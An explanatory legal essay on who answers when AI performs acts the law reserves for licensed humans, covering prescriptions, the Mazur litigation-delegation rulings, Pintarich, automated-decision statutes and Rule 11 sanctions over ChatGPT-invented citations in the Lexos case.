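# When AI performs acts the law reserves for humans: delegation, signatures, command and liability

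## Acts the law reserves for humans, and the ways a person answers for them

A reserved act is one that law or regulation allows only a licensed, authorised or commissioned person to perform. Examples include prescribing medicine, signing a lawyer's court filing, giving the audit opinion on a company's accounts, commanding a merchant ship and ordering a military attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the work inside these acts, and courts, regulators and armed forces have to decide who answers for them when it does. Their rules differ from field to field but share ideas about power, duty and blame, most of which a single prescription can illustrate.

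In the United States, a pharmacist may dispense oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* (2015) sets this rule for drugs that are too toxic, or otherwise too dangerous, to use safely without such a practitioner's supervision. A licensed surgeon can prescribe oxycodone for a patient going home after a knee operation. If software read the same patient's chart and sent the pharmacy an order for the same drug at the same dose, no licensed practitioner would have prescribed it, and the pharmacist could not lawfully dispense the tablets. Dispensing them anyway would make them "misbranded", the term Congress also uses for drugs with false labels.

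### Why legislatures reserve acts

About one US job in four requires an occupational licence, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Barbers and lawyers both need one. The usual justification is competence, which *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, treats as the core purpose of professional licensing. The article draws on the judge and scholar Richard Posner to link the case for reserving the work itself, and not just the job title, to the harm a practitioner can do. That harm can range from a bad haircut to a fatal opioid overdose.

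A licence also gives the public someone to hold responsible. A patient can sue a surgeon for malpractice and the state medical board can take away the surgeon's licence, so the surgeon has reason to be careful. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Marketplace that a bar association can send a cease-and-desist letter to an unlicensed person who writes contracts for others, but when ChatGPT writes the contract, it is hard to know whether to pursue the user who typed the prompt or OpenAI, the developer. According to *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, discipline is the part of the licensing system that fits AI worst, because the threat of a sanction may hold a human to the professional standard but is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves. The paper adds that disciplining the programmers makes less sense the more the system's behaviour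 comes from what it learned.

The law reserves some acts for reasons other than skill and discipline. A company pays the auditor who checks its accounts, so legislatures want the auditor to be independent of the client as well as competent. For warships, the concern is allegiance. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship counts as a warship only if an officer commissioned by the government commands it and its crew is under armed forces discipline. A skilled navigator without a commission does not meet that test, because other states need to know which government is responsible for the ship's weapons.

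Allensworth also suspects a less public-spirited motive, protecting lawyers' incomes from cheap machine-made contracts. Her suspicion is plausible in the case she describes of a Tennessee board pursuing someone who had installed a neighbour's doorbell camera without an alarm installer's licence, but much less so for opioids.

### Five terms and one prescription

*Authority* is the legal power to perform an act or order it done. The surgeon's authority to prescribe oxycodone comes from her state licence and a federal registration, not from the clinic. Lawyers also use the word for a private arrangement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a 1958 Australian judgment that defines agency as "an authority or capacity in one person to create legal relations" between a principal and third parties. The clinic can give its office manager this second kind of authority, for example to order bandages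 on its account, but it cannot give the manager power to prescribe, because it has no such power itself. The surgeon's own power is also limited. In a judgment published by Justia, a federal appeals court read the drug statutes to mean that a doctor who acts outside the course of professional practice is not a "practitioner".

*Responsibility* is the duty to see that a task is done properly, and it may stay with a person who has passed on the work. A secretary may prepare the oxycodone prescription for the surgeon to sign, but under the federal rule that FindLaw reproduces, the surgeon is responsible if it fails to conform to the law in any essential respect. Slides from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tell prescribers that they cannot pass on the signing. Makers of electronic prescribing software must build in the same restriction. Under the eCFR's *Digitally signing the prescription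 with the individual practitioner's private key*, a practitioner must prove her identity in two separate ways before she can use her signing key. More than one person can be responsible for the same prescription. Under the eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, the pharmacist carries a "corresponding responsibility" for controlled drugs, which federal law restricts because people abuse them.

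*Accountability* means being obliged to explain an outcome to a court, regulator or superior and to bear the consequences. If the patient stops breathing, the medical board can make the surgeon explain the dose, but not the secretary who typed it. *Liability* is a narrower legal obligation to compensate, or to be punished, for harm or breach. The surgeon may have to explain the dose and still not be liable, if the dose was reasonable.

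A *nondelegable duty* is one whose holder may freely delegate the work but stays answerable for its performance. The DEA's rule on signatures, by contrast, stops anyone else from doing the act at all. English hospitals owe their patients a nondelegable duty of safe treatment. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed this duty in its July 2026 Legal Statement on AI harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the Taskforce's view that a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes harm the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if allowing the AI was not negligent. If the knee patient were treated in a National Health Service hospital, the hospital trust could not defend itself by blaming the developer of a defective dosing tool. Whittaker, who served in the expert group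 that supported the drafting, draws the same conclusion in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

### Four consequences, and the people they reach

If the dose is ten times too high and injures the patient, he can seek compensation from the surgeon for negligence. If the clinic employs her, he can usually also claim from the clinic through vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for a wrong committed by another, typically an employer for an employee. An insurer often pays. The surgeon can also lose her licence through professional discipline. The clinic's owner doesn't face that penalty, even if he pressed her hard to hurry, because he has no medical licence.

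A careless surgeon pays damages, but criminal or military punishment generally requires more than carelessness. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), federal penalties for controlled drugs apply both to the person who issues an improper order and to the person who knowingly fills it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), prosecutors who charge a doctor with unlawful prescribing must also prove that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. A doctor or pharmacist convicted of these offences may go to prison.

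The remaining consequence is invalidity, which means the act has no legal effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an order issued outside the usual course of professional treatment or authorised research "is not a prescription". Invalidity can cause harm even when nobody is at fault, and it often harms someone blameless, such as a patient whose order the pharmacy cannot fill, a client whose unsigned filing a judge strikes out, or a company that has to buy a second audit.

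An act can easily have one of these consequences without the others. A valid prescription can be negligent and cost the surgeon's insurer a large sum, and an unlicensed person's order can be void even if the dose was right and the patient recovered. The distinction matters for AI because a court cannot collect damages from a program or imprison it, and a board cannot strike it off. Only invalidity applies as readily to software as to people, since an order that no practitioner issued is void whether a receptionist or a language model wrote it.

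### Why AI has no place in the scheme

*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, states that AI is property under current law. It cannot hold rights or bear duties, so it cannot be directly liable. It therefore owns nothing from which to pay a judgment and holds no licence that a board could revoke. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the same position for England, where AI has no legal personality and cannot owe duties.

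Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by some other legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such. If a surgeon employed by a clinic misuses a dosing tool, the clinic is liable for the surgeon's wrong. If the tool fails and no human was careless, the injured patient has no vicarious liability claim and must rely on a contract, a nondelegable duty or a claim for a defective product. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes a 2025 warning from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, about "liability gaps" in which no person is liable. The Taskforce is more confident that existing law is adequate, but it says strict liability for defective products probably does not cover pure software, which could leave such a gap.

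To decide whether a program can be treated as an employee or agent, American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Section 1.04(5) ties the word "person" to the legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations, and the official comment concludes that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", a line quoted by Wu (2026) in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, groups programs with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was on a "frolic", a private errand outside the job, but DeMott reasons that the user of a malfunctioning program has no such excuse, even if nobody foresaw the malfunction.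 Classing AI as a tool therefore prevents a patient from arguing that a clinic is liable as the program's employer, and it also denies the clinic the frolic defence.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give two reasons why the human model does not fit AI agents. First, agency requires the consent of both parties, and software cannot consent. Second, the law deters misconduct by human agents with lost pay, lawsuits and punitive damages, which a program has no reason to fear. The second reason seems more important for reserved acts, because licensing relies on fear of similar penalties.

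Comparing AI to a typewriter works less well now that AI can make choices, such as what dose to give. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that AI has gone from tool to actor while the law has not changed. They would still place legal duties on the organisation that chose to let the AI act without prior review, rather than on the AI itself. Courts have had little occasion to go further. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction against the AI company Perplexity, holding that a shopper who uses its assistant on Amazon is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Wu points out that the judges relied on the assistant running through the browser on the shopper's own machine, and that they left open how the law treats other designs. The case was also decided under an anti-hacking statute, so it is weak authority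 for medicine or war.

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids every governmental entity in the state to grant or recognise it, and lists AI alongside bodies of water, weather and plants. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature and too categorical.

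Even if an AI had legal personality, it would still need a statute allowing it to perform the particular act. A hospital, for example, is a legal person, and Congress lists hospitals among the "practitioners" in its controlled drug law, but only an *individual* practitioner can issue an oxycodone prescription. Some reformers propose AI licences or a limited legal personality. According to Legal Futures, the Law Commission has noted that someone would then have to invent a way to punish the system.

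### Adoption, supervision and waiver

Since AI cannot hold authority, it does reserved work through one of three arrangements. The simplest is adoption, in which the AI drafts and a human with authority makes the result her own. For example, a surgeon reads a prescription that software has prepared, corrects it if necessary, and signs it. The law doesn't have to change for this, because the rule that covers a secretary's draft already makes the signer responsible for the result.

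Under supervision, the AI does the work and an authorised person oversees it without adopting each item. A solicitor might let software handle routine steps in hundreds of small claims and inspect a sample. Whether that is lawful depends on whether the statute lets anyone but the named person do the work. English courts have had to consider this question of supervised delegation. The law does not allow it for oxycodone prescriptions, which the practitioner must sign every time. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* argues that a licensed professional who does not understand the technology is not qualified to oversee it. Artzt and deVadoss would count oversight as real only where the human has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. By that standard, a surgeon who signs three hundred drafts an hour has barely supervised them, even though signing formally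 adopts them.

In the last arrangement, the state waives or changes the law. Utah does this through regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts in which the state suspends named rules for an AI company for a limited time. This is compatible with Utah's ban on its agencies recognising AI as a person, because a waiver removes the requirement for a human at a certain step without making the software a practitioner. The parties therefore have to settle in writing who answers for that step. A state can suspend only its own rules, so federal rules still apply.

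### The five reserved acts

Laws vary in how precisely they identify the person responsible. In United States federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the signature of at least one attorney of record, or of the party if the party has no lawyer. When an audit firm reports on a British company, the Companies Act 2006 requires one individual, the "senior statutory auditor", to sign in their own name on the firm's behalf. Auditors generally call this person the engagement partner. The Law of the Sea Convention requires each flag state, the state where a ship is registered, to ensure that a qualified master is in charge of the ship. The wording is loosest for attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States has not ratified, places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whatever their rank,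 and separately requires states to make commanders prevent and suppress breaches.

| Reserved act | Human named | Legal source | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing a controlled drug (US) | Individual licensed practitioner | U.S. Code; Code of Federal Regulations | State medical boards, the DEA, federal prosecutors |
| Signing a court filing (US federal civil cases) | Attorney of record, or a party without a lawyer | Rule 11 | The court; state bar authorities |
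| Giving an audit opinion (UK) | Senior statutory auditor, for the firm | Companies Act 2006 | Financial Reporting Council and the accountancy bodies |
| Commanding a merchant ship | Qualified master | Law of the Sea Convention | The flag state; port states by inspection |
| Ordering an attack | Those who plan or decide upon it; their commanders | Additional Protocol I | Military and civilian courts; international tribunals for war crimes |

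## Delegation when a statute names a person

A statute that names someone does not always require that person to do the work. Many statutes name an office or a profession without saying how much of the work may be delegated, so courts must decide from the law's wording, history and purpose. The oxycodone rule is unusually strict in requiring the surgeon's own signature on every prescription.

Courts presume that a person to whom Parliament has delegated a power may not delegate it again. Lawyers often quote this presumption against sub-delegation in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*. If an Act allows a council's licensing committee to revoke a taxi driver's licence, the committee cannot leave that decision to its clerk. Courts set the presumption aside where the Act expressly allows delegation, or where Parliament cannot sensibly have expected the named person to act alone.

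### Ministers and their officials

In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food manufacturer challenged the wartime requisition of its factory. The power belonged in practice to a minister, but a senior civil servant had made the decision and signed the notice. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own. On this view the minister has not delegated anything, so the presumption against delegation does not apply. The minister answers to Parliament for the official's decision, and for giving important work to someone too junior to do it competently.

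The Carltona principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the 1975 convictions of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, for trying to escape from internment, because a junior minister had made the order detaining him. The court held that the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the matter personally. It relied on the wording of the legislation and the gravity of detention without trial.

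Carltona offers limited help with AI because it depends on the constitutional relationship between ministers and civil servants, and a program is not a civil servant. It does not cover solicitors and their staff either. In cases about solicitors, English courts have asked what the statute reserves, most recently in a dispute that began with an unpaid legal bill.

### Mazur: who is conducting the litigation?

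The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves "the conduct of litigation" to authorised persons, such as solicitors. The phrase covers issuing a claim at court, pursuing or defending it, and formal steps such as serving documents. Doing this without entitlement is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the person did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing it.

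Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, billed Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart £54,263.50 and hired a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover the debt. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers' "Head of Commercial Litigation", had no practising certificate but signed the particulars of claim, which set out the claimant's case. The High Court's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Charles Russell Speechlys LLP* (2025) records that he also took the client's instructions, submitted the claim form through the court's online system, and drafted, filed and served later documents. Robert Ashall, a solicitor and director of the firm, supervised him. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, objected that Middleton was conducting litigation unlawfully.

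The first judge paused the claim and thought it was a nullity if Middleton had issued it. A second judge let it continue, partly because the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had written that an authorised firm's employees could do reserved work. The SRA had abandoned that view by the time the case reached the High Court. In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon held that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it himself, even under a solicitor's supervision. He declined to say whether Middleton had supported the litigation or conducted it.

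The ruling unsettled much of the profession. Law centres, which give free advice to poorer clients, sometimes have five unauthorised caseworkers for each solicitor. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), most of whose members are not themselves authorised to conduct litigation, got permission to appeal.

On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*. A concession by the SRA during the hearing exposed the weakness in Sheldon's distinction. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, had argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before it goes to court. The SRA then accepted that staff could start simple debt claims by following detailed flow charts, even though the solicitor might not know that a particular claim existed. CILEX replied that if an employee can start a claim without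 approval and commit no offence, the only explanation is that the solicitor remains responsible for it.

Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, reached the same result by dividing the statutory phrase in two. He read "conduct of litigation" as the tasks themselves, and "carry on" as directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. He also relied on history, which showed that solicitors had long been able to delegate work but remained answerable for it. In 1883 the House of Lords held that law stationers who took wills to the probate registry for solicitors had broken no law, because the statutes required a qualified solicitor but did not require him to go in person. In 1940 the House of Lords ordered a solicitor to pay costs for misconduct in a case he had left to his managing clerk.

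There was a respectable argument the other way, because the 2007 Act expressly allows unauthorised people to do some conveyancing and probate work under supervision but contains no such exemption for litigation. Birss accepted that Parliament might have left the exemption out deliberately, but thought it unsafe to draw conclusions about one reserved activity from the drafting of another.

Under paragraph 187 of the judgment, an unauthorised person may perform any task within the conduct of litigation "for and on behalf of an authorised individual", provided that individual "retains responsibility for the tasks delegated". This responsibility is formal, for steps such as serving a document, and professional, including the duties to act with integrity and maintain proper standards of work. If the solicitor retains it, the solicitor is carrying on the litigation and the employee commits no offence.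 Delegation also requires "proper direction, management supervision and control", but the court left the details to regulators.

The court soon had to correct its wording. The original press summary from the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) described delegation as lawful "provided" the solicitor arranged appropriate supervision, which implied that bad supervision could be a crime. The revised judgment treats those arrangements as a matter of regulation. Legal Futures' *SRA set to issue Mazur guidance* reports that the Law Society then changed its guidance, in which it had told firms they could commit the offence by supervising inadequately.

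Lady Justice Andrews agreed with Birss but warned that the delegation must be real. She wrote that the question is whether the unauthorised person "is in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If not, that person commits an offence. CILEX accepted that a solicitor could stay responsible during a week's holiday but not a year's sabbatical.

### The regulator's guidance

*Effective supervision* (SRA, 2026), revised guidance published on 12 June, allows a solicitor to delegate litigation either task by task or through a standard process that sends unusual cases back to the supervisor. Either way, the solicitor must be able to show that they directed the progress of any given matter. For high-risk work, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. For standardised, low-risk work, checking a small sample of files may be enough if it includes some that the employee did not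 refer to the supervisor.

Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes fictional examples of bad supervision from the SRA. In one, a solicitor with her own caseload supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work only every few months. In another, paralegals advise clients on new leases from a template that nobody updates when the developer changes its terms. The supervising partner checks none of the outgoing advice, so the error lasts more than five years and the firm pays a £15,000 fine. Software could easily repeat this kind of mistake much faster.

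### Is AI a tool or something to supervise?

Unlike Middleton, who was an unauthorised person, software is not a person. Philip Young, founder of the AI law firm Garfield, relied on this difference after the High Court ruling. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he argued that his software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so cannot conduct litigation. On this view, the software is a tool and the solicitor using it does the work. The SRA's August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), is consistent with that view, reminding solicitors that they remain accountable for their work however they prepare it.

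Young is right that software cannot commit the offence, but his argument does not show that an authorised person is carrying on the litigation. Under the Court of Appeal's decision, that person must direct and control the tasks and accept responsibility for them. If no solicitor does so, a court might find that an unauthorised human, perhaps the paralegal who started the program, is carrying on the litigation instead.

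It might also be the company that supplies the AI. In *Ndole*, a 2018 case that the Court of Appeal discussed at length in *Mazur*, an unauthorised company had served a claim form for a client with no solicitor. A postal worker may deliver such a form, because that is a mechanical task, but this company had taken responsibility for service and so needed authorisation. The client's consent could not fix this, because the right to conduct one's own case is personal and cannot be delegated. A technology company whose AI ran lawsuits for people who represent themselves would therefore be in a much weaker position than a law firm using the same program.

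The objection to treating AI like a paralegal is that supervision assumes someone who can be directed. The SRA expects supervision always to include some direct discussion between supervisor and supervisee, and expects junior staff to flag problems in good time and stay within the limits of their assigned work. A paralegal can recognise that a claim looks wrong, telephone the solicitor and refuse to file it. A program may stop and ask for help, but only if it is designed to do so reliably.

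This objection is weaker against simple software. A program that fills in a debt claim by following a fixed flow chart fits the SRA's concession in Mazur better than a paralegal does, because it will not skip a box through inattention. The solicitor directs every such claim in advance by approving the chart. A system that chooses the next procedural step is harder to fit within the concession, because the solicitor may not have approved anything that determines the choice.

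Akber Datoo, a Law Society council member, similarly argues in the Law Gazette that the Act does not identify when an AI system stops being a tool and begins, in substance, to run part of the litigation. If a system drafts the pleading and triggers its filing after only nominal review, he asks whether the named solicitor is really conducting the case or "merely absorbing responsibility for a process driven elsewhere". He compares such a lawyer to a fuse, which does not direct the current but fails when the system is under strain.

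The reasoning in Mazur probably carries over to AI, because the test depends on what the solicitor does and not on who or what performs the task. A solicitor does not meet that test just by calling the AI a tool. Given the court's correction to its judgment, a solicitor who directs an AI system and accepts responsibility for it, but checks its work badly, seems more likely to face professional discipline than prosecution. If the solicitor directs the system in name only, Andrews's warning suggests that any unauthorised person who is really running the case risks prosecution.

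According to CMS, a law firm, the Law Society urged the SRA to clarify how Mazur applies to AI used in litigation. The June guidance addresses this only briefly, requiring that AI output receive "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" and that an authorised individual keep ultimate responsibility. The SRA accepts sampling for a paralegal's routine work, but the passage on AI does not settle whether sampling is enough for a program's work.

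### Garfield, an AI firm with named solicitors

Garfield.Law avoids many of these difficulties because its software has limited freedom to act. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the firm handles small claims for businesses whose customers owe them no more than £10,000. Young, an experienced commercial litigator, founded it with a quantum physicist. The SRA authorised the firm in 2025, after checking how it would control the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest.

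Garfield takes a step only when the client has approved it, and it cannot propose case law, where language models are prone to invent authorities. The client's approval is useful but is not legal supervision, because a café owner who knows whether a customer paid for the catering may not know whether the claim form is legally sound. The firm therefore does its own supervision and monitoring, and oversees claims more closely during the launch phase.

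Named solicitors are accountable for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The regulator has licensed the firm, which has human lawyers, and the software holds no authorisation. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* reports that the SRA has since authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, in the same way as any other law firm.

### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

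In Mazur, the court could treat who did the work as secondary because issuing a debt claim is a task one person can perform for another. Other statutes reserve a decision for a particular official. If software produces the outcome and no official has made up their mind, there may be no decision to attribute to anyone.

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest, a power that the statute gives to the Commissioner of Taxation. An officer with delegated authority entered some details into a template, and a computer system generated a letter that the officer did not read before it went out. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the letter stated that the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive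 of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part.

All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but he still lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it by an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much, and had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the underlying tax.

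Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that this was how decisions usually come about but thought the description was becoming "an artefact of the past". He asked instead whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing the typist's error, nobody would doubt that it was a decision. Kerr also thought officials should not be able to renounce a letter by pointing to what they had been thinking, especially after a bank had relied on it.

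Kerr's approach is fairer to people who receive official letters, because they cannot know what an officer was thinking. It did not prevail, and the High Court of Australia refused leave for a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

The case is limited authority on AI because a human officer was handling the file and had authority to decide, and the computer merely put the wrong paragraph in his letter. The majority did not have to consider a system that an agency had deliberately set up to decide by itself. Applied literally, though, their test would mean that such a system's output had no legal effect as a decision unless a statute provided otherwise. The Australian majority would not treat an official as having decided something he had not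 considered, whereas the Court of Appeal in Mazur was willing to treat a solicitor as carrying on a claim without knowing of it.

### Statutes that attribute a computer's decision to an official

Australia's Parliament had already addressed this problem for immigration in 2001, when it added section 495A to the Migration Act 1958. The section lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions that the Act assigns to the minister. The law then treats the program's decision as the minister's own. Nobody has to reach a conclusion about the individual case, so the problem that defeated Pintarich does not arise. If the program was not functioning correctly, section 495B allows the minister to substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant.

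In *Pintarich*, Kerr cited a similar provision in section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make welfare benefit decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, provided one of the Secretary of State's officers is responsible for its operation. In effect, Parliament extended to computers what *Carltona* had allowed for civil servants.

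These statutes attribute a program's decision to the minister but do not guarantee that it is right. If a program applies the wrong visa criteria, the applicant can challenge the result as the minister's own error. It is harder to apply these statutes when the minister must be "satisfied" of something, as the Migration Act requires before a visa is granted. A program can easily check whether an applicant has paid a fee, but it is less clear what it means for the minister to be satisfied, through a program, that an applicant is telling the truth. Huggins (2021), in *Addressing Disconnection*, counts both fixed rules and machine learning as automated systems, and section 495A refers simply to "computer programs". The section therefore seems broad enough to cover AI, although Parliament had much simpler software in mind when it enacted it.

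Later reform in Australia grew out of the scandal over "Robodebt", an automated scheme through which the government unlawfully demanded repayment of welfare benefits on the basis of averaged income data. In 2023 a Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. Separately, from 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require the agencies and businesses it covers to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The amendments do not redefine "decision", so they would not have helped Pintarich hold the tax office to its letter.

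## The lawyer's signature on a court filing

In *Mazur*, the Court of Appeal accepted that an English solicitor may carry on a claim without knowing that it exists. An American lawyer who signs a federal court filing has much less freedom to delegate, because by signing, the lawyer vouches for its contents. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, traces the practice to the English equity courts of Sir Thomas More's day, when signing meant only that a lawyer had examined the pleading's form. The idea that a lawyer who signed also vouched for the merits seems to date from the 1800s.

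AI has made that idea harder to rely on, because language models sometimes invent cases and quotations, which lawyers call hallucinations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts 367 federal cases involving AI-made errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signature on pleadings, written motions and other papers. The court must strike an unsigned paper, removing it from consideration, unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

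A lawyer who signs, files, submits or later argues from a paper certifies, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that she has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. She certifies on the same basis that her legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, that her factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation, and that the evidence justifies her denials of the other side's claims.

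A brief that relies on an invented case breaches the certificate about the law, since a fake opinion is not existing law. Good faith is not a defense, because the committee that revised the rule in 1993 wanted an objective standard that would rule out what it called the "empty-head pure-heart" justification. But a lawyer does not promise to be right. In its notes, the committee told judges to avoid hindsight and ask what was reasonable to believe when the lawyer submitted the paper.

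An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve a motion on the lawyer and wait 21 days. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent may not file the motion. If she doesn't, the judge can make her pay the opponent's legal fees. A judge can also act without a motion, by ordering the lawyer to explain why she has not broken the rule. She then has no grace period, but any fine goes to the court and the judge cannot award fees to the opponent. Richmond describes a split over whether judges who act without a motion must find bad faith. The Second Circuit requires it, because the lawyer had no chance to withdraw the paper, while the First and Fifth Circuits apply the objective standard.

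The judge may sanction any attorney, law firm or party responsible for the breach, but only as far as deterrence requires. Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. A judge may not fine a client for a lawyer's frivolous legal argument.

### Why the duty is personal

The Supreme Court explained the signer's duty in a dispute about a film script. Northern Calloway accused Marvel Entertainment Group and others of developing his script without permission. The defendants pointed out that documents attached to Calloway's own complaint gave them the right to do so. His lawyer, Ray LeFlore, then alleged that they had forged Calloway's signatures on those documents. The trial judge found that the allegation had no basis in fact and that LeFlore had not investigated it properly. The judge ordered LeFlore's firm to pay $100,000, then made LeFlore personally liable for half of that because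 the firm had not existed for much of the case.

Justice Scalia (1989), writing for eight justices in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, held that courts could sanction only the individual lawyer who signed a filing, not the firm. The version of Rule 11 then in force told courts to sanction "the person who signed", and it required a signature in the attorney's individual name, so the sanction fell on that individual. The defendants pointed out that partners normally answer for one another's authorised acts. Scalia replied that Rule 11 departs from the usual assumption that people can delegate their duties. The signer cannot leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing he represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment".

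The signer's duty is stricter than the nondelegable duty of an English hospital, which may leave treatment to others as long as it remains responsible for the result. Someone else may draft the brief, but the signer must judge it personally. In *Business Guides* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court placed the same duty on a client who signs a paper while represented by a lawyer.

Justice Marshall dissented in *Pavelic* because he thought a firm that risked paying would supervise its lawyers better, and that the trial judge was best placed to decide whom to punish. The 1993 revision largely gave him the result he wanted. A court must now hold a firm jointly responsible for a breach by its partner, associate or employee, unless circumstances are exceptional. The revision left the signer's own duty in place, and judges still cite *Pavelic* for what a signature means.

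The committee also deleted a sentence stating that a signature certifies the signer has read the paper. It thought the sentence unnecessary because nobody could meet the other obligations without reading the paper, but two of the lawyers in the next case had not read the filing.

### Five signatures in Kansas

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered five lawyers whose names appeared on the same two briefs. Lexos accused the retailer Overstock of infringing its patents on changing the cursor image on a website. Overstock asked the judge to decide the case without a trial and to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used only part of the agreed definition of "cursor image".

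Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, wrote most of the reply brief about the expert during a family medical emergency. He asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, then told it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request. The finished brief contained quotations that do not appear in any judgment, real cases that supported the opposite position, and an invented decision called *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. The case number given for *Hockett* belonged to a social security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge reading the brief, had handled.

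Overstock listed the errors in its response, and eight days later Lexos asked to file a corrected brief. Robinson ordered every lawyer on the signature blocks to explain himself. Seth asked her to blame him alone. She found all five in breach because none had verified the citations, publicly admonished them, and then set further sanctions according to each man's fault.

| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Further sanction | Court's reason |
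|---|---|---|---|
| Seth, co-counsel | Used ChatGPT, did not check its citations and told nobody | $5,000 fine; loss of permission to appear in the case; must report himself to state disciplinary authorities and file a certificate of his firm's checking procedures | Most at fault; used a tool he did not understand; remorseful, but played down how much of the brief it had affected |
| Joe, lead counsel and head of his firm | Never read either brief | $3,000 fine; must adopt checking procedures at his firm and certify them | Lent his name without any review; did not accept that he had breached a duty |
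| Kula, senior counsel in Joe's firm | Never read either brief; worked on a different motion and was abroad on the filing date | $3,000 fine | Lent his name without any review; did not accept that he had breached a duty |
| Cooper, local counsel | Read both briefs on the day they were due, did not check the citations, and filed them | $1,000 fine | Relied blindly on co-counsel, but admitted his duty, showed remorse and changed his firm's practice |
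| Doell, associate in Joe's firm | Drafted other parts of one brief and made small edits to Seth's | None | In breach, but the most junior; his superiors neither told nor expected him to check a senior lawyer's law |

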